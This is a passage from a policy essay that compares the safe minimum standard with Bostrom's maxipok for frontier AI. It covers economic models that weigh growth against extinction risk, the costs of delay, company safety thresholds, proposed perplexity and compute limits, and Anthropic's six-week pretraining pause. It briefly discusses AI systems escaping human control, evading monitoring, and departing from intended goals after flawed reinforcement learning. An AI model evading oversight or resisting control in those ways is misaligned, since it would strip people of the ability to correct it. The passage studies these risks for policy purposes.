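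He also argues that larger societies need strict safety rules less often, because they can draw on savings, trade and help from other regions when a local resource fails. He would reserve such rules for "daunting threats". This suggests that the two rules should give the most similar advice when the danger is global, because humanity as a whole has no outside source of help. A fishing village, by contrast, can buy food elsewhere after its fishery collapses.

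Maxipok can rank options that all risk catastrophe, as long as someone supplies the probabilities. Bostrom compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. People may eventually draw a black ball, a technology that makes mass destruction easy and allows no effective defense. Governments might have to monitor everyone on Earth to prevent its use, but he warns that without safeguards such control could itself lead to permanent stagnation or a totalitarian regime.

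Suppose unrestricted invention carries a 6 percent risk of extinction. Monitoring would reduce this to 1 percent but create a 4 percent risk of permanent tyranny, for a total risk of 5 percent. Maxipok then favors monitoring. If the risk of tyranny were 6 percent, the total would be 7 percent, and maxipok would favor unrestricted invention. Nobody has data that could distinguish 4 percent from 6, since no government has ever monitored the whole world. Bishop and Scott would deny that a meaningful figure exists. Bostrom would still ask for the most reasonable degree of belief, but reasonable people could differ by enough to reverse the decision.

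In some cases, Bostrom doesn't need a probability. He imagines an event whose only significant effect is to reduce biodiversity, without harming humans or any other beings whose welfare matters. Even though we may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, we have a reason to prevent the event if it might be bad and certainly isn't good. Defenders of the standard could use this argument for an obscure species that costs nothing to save. The argument doesn't help with the dam or with global monitoring, because in those cases preventing one loss makes another more likely.

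Maxipok also does not rank existential catastrophes by how bad they are. Bostrom notes that some theories of value recognize "hellish" conditions much worse than death, but he leaves them aside. If one policy carried a 5 percent risk of painless extinction and another a 4 percent risk of everlasting torment, maxipok would favor the second, though most people would probably choose the first.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Both going ahead and refusing could lead to serious losses. The paper considers the interests of people who already exist rather than applying maxipok. For these people, dying of old age is a loss that superintelligence might prevent. Under maxipok, their deaths would not be an existential catastrophe as long as later generations could still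 fulfill humanity's potential. In a note introducing the paper, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyze the timing that would minimize existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done".

Sometimes people can avoid a choice between irreversible losses by finding another option. If the operators of the imaginary dam could first establish the warm-water fish somewhere else, as biologists did with the snail darter, they could release the cold water without deciding which species mattered more.

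## What would it cost to delay advanced AI?

A government can't apply the safe minimum standard to AI without some idea of what restraint would cost, because the standard requires restraint only if the cost is tolerable. Restraint could mean spending more on safety while development continues, delaying development by a year or two or by decades, or banning it for good. Economists have only recently tried to estimate these costs. Their estimates vary enormously, mainly because they depend on how much a rich society gains from becoming far richer and on whether AI would help people live longer.

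### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. Each year that society uses the AI, it has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society has to choose how many years to run it. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up", but uses it to illustrate the trade-off.

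American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years a middle-aged person might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore has an expected cost of 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The AI raises consumption by 10 percent, which is more than this cost, so society should use it.

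As people get richer, they will give up more consumption to stay alive. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected cost of another year is then also 10 percent. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society stops only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is

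e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.67

Society in this model therefore accepts a 33 percent risk of extinction. But if the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the first year of using the AI costs 12 percent of consumption and gains 10 percent, so society never uses it.

Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, γ, which is 1 for log utility and higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. With γ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much to well-being as the one before. If a year at today's American standard of living is worth 6, no amount of wealth can make a year worth more than 7. With γ = 2, society runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent risk. With γ = 3, it accepts a 2 percent risk.

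Jones's second model is closer to a decision about a ban. Society either adopts AI now, with a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately, or does without it forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking:

| What AI brings if it goes well | Almost log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
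| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and the death rate halves | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

For anyone with γ of 2 or more, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth, because well-being has the same upper limit in both cases. That limit doesn't apply to longer lives, since each added year is worth about as much as any other. For an individual, a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce the chance of dying. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is a lot to expect of any technology.

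Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption at once and γ = 2. When Jones discounts the future much less, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy more. If AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Someone who follows maxipok would count the longer lives only if they made an OK outcome more likely.

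Jones also points out that the models treat the death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance of extinction as equally bad. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and modeling it that way would lower all these figures.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that could do all human work and would take over important decisions. They assume it raises growth to 30 percent a year and discount the future at 3 percent. With log utility, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent, in the same range as Jones's figure. With γ = 2, which they consider realistic, it is about 1 in 100,000. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop such AI.

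Jones's 4.9 percent is nearly 5,000 times Growiec and Prettner's figure, although both models use γ = 2. The main reason is the difference in how they value life. Jones sets a year of life equal to six years' consumption whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people already consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. With γ = 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, or nearly $2 billion. People take everyday risks, such as driving to work, that don't fit so high a value, so Jones's figure is the better guide.

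### From a ban to a delay

The highest acceptable risk also measures what a ban would cost. If society would take a 4.9 percent risk of extinction to get AI, then giving up an AI that was certain to be safe would lose 4.9 percent of the well-being it could have had. Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, but the equations of the second model also give the cost of a delay. Suppose growth and death rates stay at their ordinary levels during the delay, and society then adopts a safe AI. The loss of well-being (a calculation that extends Jones's model and isn't in the paper) is:

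| Assumptions | One-year delay | Ten-year delay | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost log utility | 0.7% | 6.4% | 35% |
| γ = 2 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate | 0.6% | 5.8% | 29% |

A one-year delay that eliminated the danger would therefore be worthwhile if the danger was greater than 0.2 to 0.7 percent, depending on the row. A ban would be justified only if the danger was at least 5 to 35 percent. Someone can consistently think that the danger from AI is too small to justify a ban but large enough to justify waiting several years.

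These figures don't show whether waiting would make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models how an AI company could use the time. The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

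In Gan's plan, the company stops developing stronger models and puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original path up to a year late. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so after a year's delay, the company can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest to continue working on safety.

Gan measures the cost of the plan as the value customers lose when AI services are worse or unavailable. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to keep the risk below about 1 percent a month, the total risk falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, seven and a half months of safety work is enough, and customers lose 4.1 percent. Nobody has measured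 how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than this, keeping the risk below the same limit would require a longer delay. Gan's measure leaves out AI's possible benefits to health, which matter most in Bostrom's analysis.

### What waiting costs people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence measures costs in years of life. It assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

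(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent applies only if the alternative is never launching at all, and it treats an expected year of life as equally valuable however long someone has already lived. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. He therefore adds discounting, diminishing returns to longer life and, most importantly, the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. The next table shows the best delay in the simplest version with waiting, which has no discounting:

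| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so if it is 10 percent, waiting a year lowers a 20 percent risk by 2 percentage points, to 18 percent. But one person in 40 dies during that year and loses an 80 percent chance of a very long life. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also about 2 percentage points, so the best delay is only a few months. If the risk halves each year, waiting reduces it much more at first, but the remaining risk soon becomes too small to justify more deaths.

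Discounting usually lengthens the delay, because it reduces the value of life in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the eight months become 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, discounting can shorten the delay, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test the finished system, at least for a year or so. In several versions of the model, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it widely. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

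These calculations consider only people now alive, so they don't apply maxipok, which would lead to very different advice in the same model. Under maxipok, ordinary deaths would not count, and the best delay would depend on how the yearly fall in the risk from AI compares with the yearly existential risk from everything else. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while other existential risks add up to 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure). Waiting about 29 years would then give the best chance of an OK outcome, whereas the best wait for people now alive would be eight months. Roughly half of the people now alive would die during those 29 years.

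Delay would also harm some people more than others. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if superintelligence goes badly and less time to wait for it to become safer, so Bostrom expects the best launch date for them to be earlier than for people who are young and comfortable. If ordinary medicine slowed aging before superintelligence arrived, waiting would do less harm to everyone, and the best delay could be much longer.

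The earlier table of delay costs and Bostrom's models both assume that society can choose how long a delay lasts, but Bostrom warns that the length depends partly on the kind of pause. If the leading company stops to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international prohibition has no such limit, and a moratorium that governments meant to be short could become permanent. The estimated cost of a short delay should therefore include the cost of a permanent ban multiplied by the chance that the delay becomes one. In the γ = 2 row of the delay table, a 5 percent chance would add about 0.2 percent, roughly doubling the cost of a one-year delay.

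### Spending on safety

A society that doesn't want to wait could spend more on safety and let development continue. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

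Jones's model assumes that society will develop AI whatever happens and must decide how much to spend each year to make it safer. These are the main assumptions in the baseline case:

- The risk of extinction is 1 percent, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated.
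- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

The best level of spending in this case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the risk is only 0.5 percent. Jones also ran the model many times with values drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level averaged more than 8 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in most cases. The exceptions combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones shows that the case for spending more need not depend on counting future generations, which would only raise the figures.

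But the baseline assumptions don't seem to support so much spending, at least in the March 2025 draft. Under those assumptions, spending a full year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The draft appears to measure spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline model would be zero until the risk reached somewhere between 2 and 3 percent.

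The spending would be justified if the risk were higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, spending the same year's GDP would buy a risk reduction worth $125,000 per person. The first few billion dollars might also reduce the risk far more than the model assumes. The result depends mostly on how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it, and Jones had to guess at both.

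Growiec and Prettner find that people would pay much more. With log utility, a planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. In their scenario, consumption grows by 30 percent a year and increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it forever means always being about seven years behind. The result depends on that growth, and it measures what safety would be worth, not the spending needed to achieve it.

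### Forgone gains and intolerable costs

Spending 1 percent of GDP on AI safety would cost an American about $850 a year, compared with a cent and a half for the condor. That is still less than the United States spends on defense, and Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the cost of conservation to be moderate compared with defense spending. It would be hard to call the 1 percent intolerable. Growiec and Prettner's 87.5 percent would leave the average American with about $5,000 a year to live on until growth made up for the loss, which is much closer to the extreme deprivation in Randall's model.

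Delaying advanced AI would be expensive. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, waiting a year would leave consumption about 8 percent lower in every later year than without the delay. Conservation economists would count this as a cost, since most of Bishop's $3 million for the condor was also income that society never received. But consumption would keep growing during the delay, so the average person would not become poorer than today. For people with γ = 2, the 8 percent matters little because they would already be rich when they lost it. On Crowards's net measure, a one-year delay that removed even a 1 percent risk of extinction would have a negative cost under all three sets of assumptions in the delay table.

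If AI brought only faster growth, even a permanent ban would not be the kind of sacrifice that conservation economists called intolerable. At 2 percent annual growth, living standards in a country without advanced AI would still double about every 35 years, a very different situation from that of Randall's starving community.

A long delay or a ban would come closest to being intolerable if AI could prevent a large share of deaths. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would soon have saved most of them, a ten-year delay would lead to hundreds of millions of avoidable deaths. This argument depends on the benefits coming soon, and Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. The 1,400 years also depend on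 medicine that doesn't exist.

Even then, people could disagree about whether the cost clause applies. These deaths are no more frequent than they would have been without AI, and every earlier society has had to bear them. But a patient who dies during the delay loses as much as one who dies because a regulator held back a working drug. No government can compensate someone who dies before a cure arrives, the way New South Wales could have compensated its loggers for lost income.

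## What does each rule imply for frontier AI?

To apply the safe minimum standard to AI, a government would have to decide what it was protecting and where the danger began, even if it knew what it would lose by delaying. Economists don't appear to have published such an application, so any attempt has to extrapolate from what Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop wrote about soils and condors. Maxipok needs less adapting because Bostrom had a badly programmed superintelligence in mind from the start.

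### What would the standard protect?

Human survival is the obvious thing for the safe minimum standard to protect, but it is hard to treat as a resource. A herd of antelope shrinks before it is in danger of dying out, so a government has time to notice. The human population could still be growing when an AI system became impossible to stop, so tracking its size might not reveal the danger in time.

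People's ability to correct their mistakes fits the safe minimum standard better. It includes being able to see what an AI system is doing, switch it off, and retrain or replace it. This ability can shrink gradually, and it can recover if researchers learn to control systems they couldn't control before. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted to preserve something similar, a nation's capacity to adapt.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, also put control first in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, that is a safe minimum standard with no exception for when the cost is too high.

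Human control of AI isn't enough, though, if only a few people have it. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI could correct his own mistakes while preventing anyone else from correcting them. The standard would therefore have to protect other people's ability to overrule whoever runs the systems. OpenAI counts competition between companies as one defense against concentrated power, but competition also makes companies reluctant to slow down.

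Some lawyers would use cost-benefit analysis instead. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) imagines a policymaker who has to regulate a technology such as AI while experts disagree about whether disaster is possible. Phillips-Robins rejects Knightian uncertainty because any decision implies a view of the probabilities. That is true, but inferring a probability from a decision adds no evidence beyond what the decision was based on. Phillips-Robins also warns against relying on the numbers alone when a policy depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and wants agencies to add a careful written justification.

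### Where might the critical zone begin?

The safe minimum standard sets a minimum for antelope, but for AI it would set an upper limit on what systems can do relative to the safeguards people have. The critical zone would begin where people could no longer count on recovering from a mistake.

OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is more worried about recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that companies must not let this happen without human oversight. The line is hard to draw because companies already use AI to filter training data and speed up calculations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a range from such routine uses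 to a model that builds its successor without any human understanding the process, and he thinks the line belongs somewhere in between.

Under Ciriacy-Wantrup's idea of economic irreversibility, the zone could begin earlier. Suppose hospitals, power grids and food deliveries came to depend on AI that people could still physically switch off. If switching it off would cause a famine, people would probably leave it running even after they stopped trusting it. They would then have lost control of it in the economic sense.

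A cautious government would also need a margin, partly because AI abilities grow in jumps. Suppose experts think control becomes doubtful somewhere between 170 and 200 on some scale of ability, and each new model scores up to 10 points higher than the last (invented figures). A model at 165 is below that range, but the next one could score 175. To stay below the range, a company would have to stop at 160 unless it could predict the next score more accurately.

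The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed much wider margins in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The paper sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. For a system strong in two of these, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below an authorized level. The institute compares this with the American requirement that a nuclear plant's estimated risk of a meltdown be less than one in a million a year. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need a mathematical proof that people could control it, including proof that it would never resist being turned off. Any system that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train would be illegal until countries agreed to lift the limit.

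The proof requirement is so strict that it might work as a ban. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes, and hopes that AI will soon be able to write verifiable programs to replace them. It also claims that narrower tools could deliver almost all the benefits people expect from general AI, such as better cancer diagnosis and safer roads. If so, restraint would mean giving up little, and the cost clause would hardly matter. But it is much less certain that narrower tools could deliver the very long lives in Bostrom's model.

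### What companies promise, and when they make exceptions

AI companies' safety policies already include some parts of the safe minimum standard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, one sign that a model is "Critical" is that, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

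The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a competitor was already endangering the world.

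Bishop allows an exception when a society can't bear the cost of protection, whereas the companies allow one when a company's restraint may no longer protect anyone. If one crew stops fishing while the others carry on, the stock collapses anyway and the cautious crew has only lost its income. Conservation economists addressed their rule to society, which can impose limits on every crew, but a single AI company can't meet the standard however strict its policy is.

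The excuse is better for some dangers than for others. If one company's model already gives terrorists instructions for a weapon, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little danger. Loss of control is different, because each uncontrolled system is another chance of disaster. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of permanently escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75 percent, nearly double the risk from one system.

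The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 is closer to the safe minimum standard. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. As with a listed species, protection is the default, and people who want to go ahead have to make their case. The statement makes no exception for high costs and doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be. If "broad" meant nearly everyone, a few determined skeptics could keep the prohibition in place for decades.

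Someone would also have to decide when to lift such a prohibition or make an exception to it. Under the institute's tiers, national authorities approve individual systems, and only an international agreement can lift the limit on computing. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI, but admitted that the company didn't know how to design a process for this. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model's release and its use inside the company that developed it, through a defined process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions.

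In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports that power on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is immature, but he still prefers that government make them, since companies would be judging their own products. The Endangered Species Committee is a warning, because a determined government bypassed the committee's ordinary tests in 2026.

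### Can one number mark the line?

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits that rise over time. A company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. Altman said the limits could increase as confidence in safety grows and as humans become more capable (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). According to Constantin, the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies later fill in the gaps, but when the limits rise would still depend on whose confidence in safety counts.

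OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure. It scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most other training methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, and published OpenAI's own scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

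Kaplan replied on December 4. He agreed that the score, which he calls pretraining loss, is an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. First, it does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where rewards teach it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

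A company could also easily game the measure, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

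Independent evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, despite being almost three years apart. He adds that companies split text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability grew about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If that holds for the leading companies too, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a fixed limit would at most halve the speed of progress, so a company that would have reached some dangerous ability in one year would need up to about two.

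A limit on computing power has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that some training methods produce more capable models than others with the same amount of computing. As companies find more efficient methods, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁷ operations could be as dangerous as those the Future of Life Institute wanted to prohibit.

Ciriacy-Wantrup had the same trouble with caps on farm output and preferred conditions and practices. Kaplan's proposal adds conditions by having companies track loss as well as a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei's proposed waiting period is more like a required practice. A company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones for a set period, initially 60 to 90 days. An inspector can check a date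 more easily than a model's intentions, though someone still has to decide which models count as "much more capable".

### When does delay raise the chance of an OK outcome?

Someone who follows maxipok favors a delay if it makes an OK outcome more likely and opposes it otherwise, so they don't need to draw a line. Amodei first argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), saying that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what models can do. Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe.

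The most developed argument on the other side comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that each level of technology brings some yearly risk of existential catastrophe. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk at that level and g(A) the speed at which technology passes through it. The total risk, X, and the chance of surviving forever, S, are

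X = ∫ δ(A)/g(A) dA, S = e^(−X)

To use invented figures, suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a risk of 1 percent a year, and is safe afterward. If the passage takes 20 years, X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the passage takes ten years and the chance rises to 90 percent. Stopping halfway would eventually be fatal, as it is for Bostrom's hovering rocket, because the yearly risk would continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

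If technology never becomes safe, X is infinite and speed makes no difference, so faster progress in this model either helps or does nothing. The model doesn't explain why later technology should be safe, however. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. If people consume a share x of what they could, the yearly risk is

δ = cA^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

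where c is a constant. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x falls by half, and the risk is 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what it was. A richer society can therefore buy safety without becoming poorer. It will want to if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, as in Jones's models. The risk then rises at first and later falls, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself.

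This is a serious argument against slowing all technology, but it applies less directly to delaying frontier AI. The basic result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging research on engineered pathogens may well do more good than changing the speed of everything. A company that postpones a large model while its safety researchers keep working is making a similarly selective change.

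They also give a case in which speed is disastrous. Suppose the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years, because safety policies improve over time regardless of technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the sum is infinite and extinction is certain. AI safety probably depends on both technology and time. Researchers learn faster when they have capable models to study, but a treaty or a new inspection agency takes time to set up however capable the models are.

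The danger from AI may also come from building new systems rather than from living with existing ones. It would then resemble Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the odds. Speeding up wouldn't change the total risk unless people took fewer precautions between systems, while stopping would avoid the risk from all later systems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response widens the range of cases in which speed helps, even with this kind of risk. They accept that acceleration can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. An unregulated race between companies looks like such a failure, because the companies don't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

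Racing gives an individual company a different reason to keep going. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley supposes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic should stop only if doing so is likely enough to persuade everyone else to slow down. For example, if a worldwide slowdown would raise the chance of things going well to 95 percent (an invented figure), the probability of persuading the others would have to be more than 57 percent.

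However, the rivals' 60 percent chance isn't fixed. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but defends Anthropic's position by saying that it also pulls the others toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a poor trade if even the best practices are far from adequate. If Anthropic's withdrawal gave its rivals enough extra time to raise their chance from 60 to 82 percent, maxipok would favor withdrawal.

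Amodei describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Two of his reasons for opposing a halt, the danger of letting authoritarian states build AI first and the possibility of building it safely, fit maxipok well. His other reason, AI's great benefits, fits less well unless the halt would last so long that humanity never got those benefits.

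### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company first wanted to raise its standard of alignment and security, especially to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

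Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has also said it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If it did so throughout the period of fastest progress, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

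The delay has the right form for the safe minimum standard, since Anthropic set a condition and held back training until it could be met. It satisfies the standard if training starts only once security is good enough, in which case the six weeks are an estimate of how long that takes. If training starts in January regardless, Anthropic has taken a precaution of fixed length, which is useful but doesn't keep anything above a threshold. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgment that it has met its own standard, unless the independent evaluators it has begun to admit can check.

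Society can plainly tolerate a delay of two or three days. The harshest way to measure the harm is in deaths. If superintelligence would have ended all deaths at once, which even Bostrom doesn't expect, the delay would lead to roughly 400,000 deaths. Reducing extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points would save as many people now alive, on average.

Under maxipok, the value of the six-week delay depends on how much safer it makes the model. It postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days, which gives governments and other companies almost no extra time. But Anthropic's security staff get six more weeks before there is a new model to steal, so the delay could considerably improve the company's own safety. On RogerDearnaley's figures, if the work raises Anthropic's chance of a good result from 80 to 81 percent, the delay is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about a 5 percent chance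 that a rival gets there first.

A skeptical commenter on the same post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Kaplan's objection to a perplexity limit applies here too, since a company can use computing power for reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. Responding to a different worry, that Anthropic had done nothing beyond the delay, RogerDearnaley noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. That move could matter more than the six-week delay.

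### Where the advice differs

Both rules support Anthropic's delay if the security work is real, and both support limits that bind every company over limits that bind only the careful ones. They also favor keeping any halt easy to end, at least when a government applies the standard in the way that Ciriacy-Wantrup's fear of stagnation suggests. Their advice differs in situations like these:

| Situation | Safe minimum standard | Maxipok |
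|---|---|---|
| Models are safely within the limit, but waiting would make the next one safer still | Go ahead | Wait, unless waiting adds more risk than it removes |
| Models have reached the limit, and more time no longer improves safety | Stop, unless the cost is intolerable | Go ahead if stopping would lead to permanent stagnation or a worse risk |
| A careless rival is about to cross the limit first | Bind the rival too, since one company can't meet the standard alone | Go ahead if that gives the best chance of an OK outcome |

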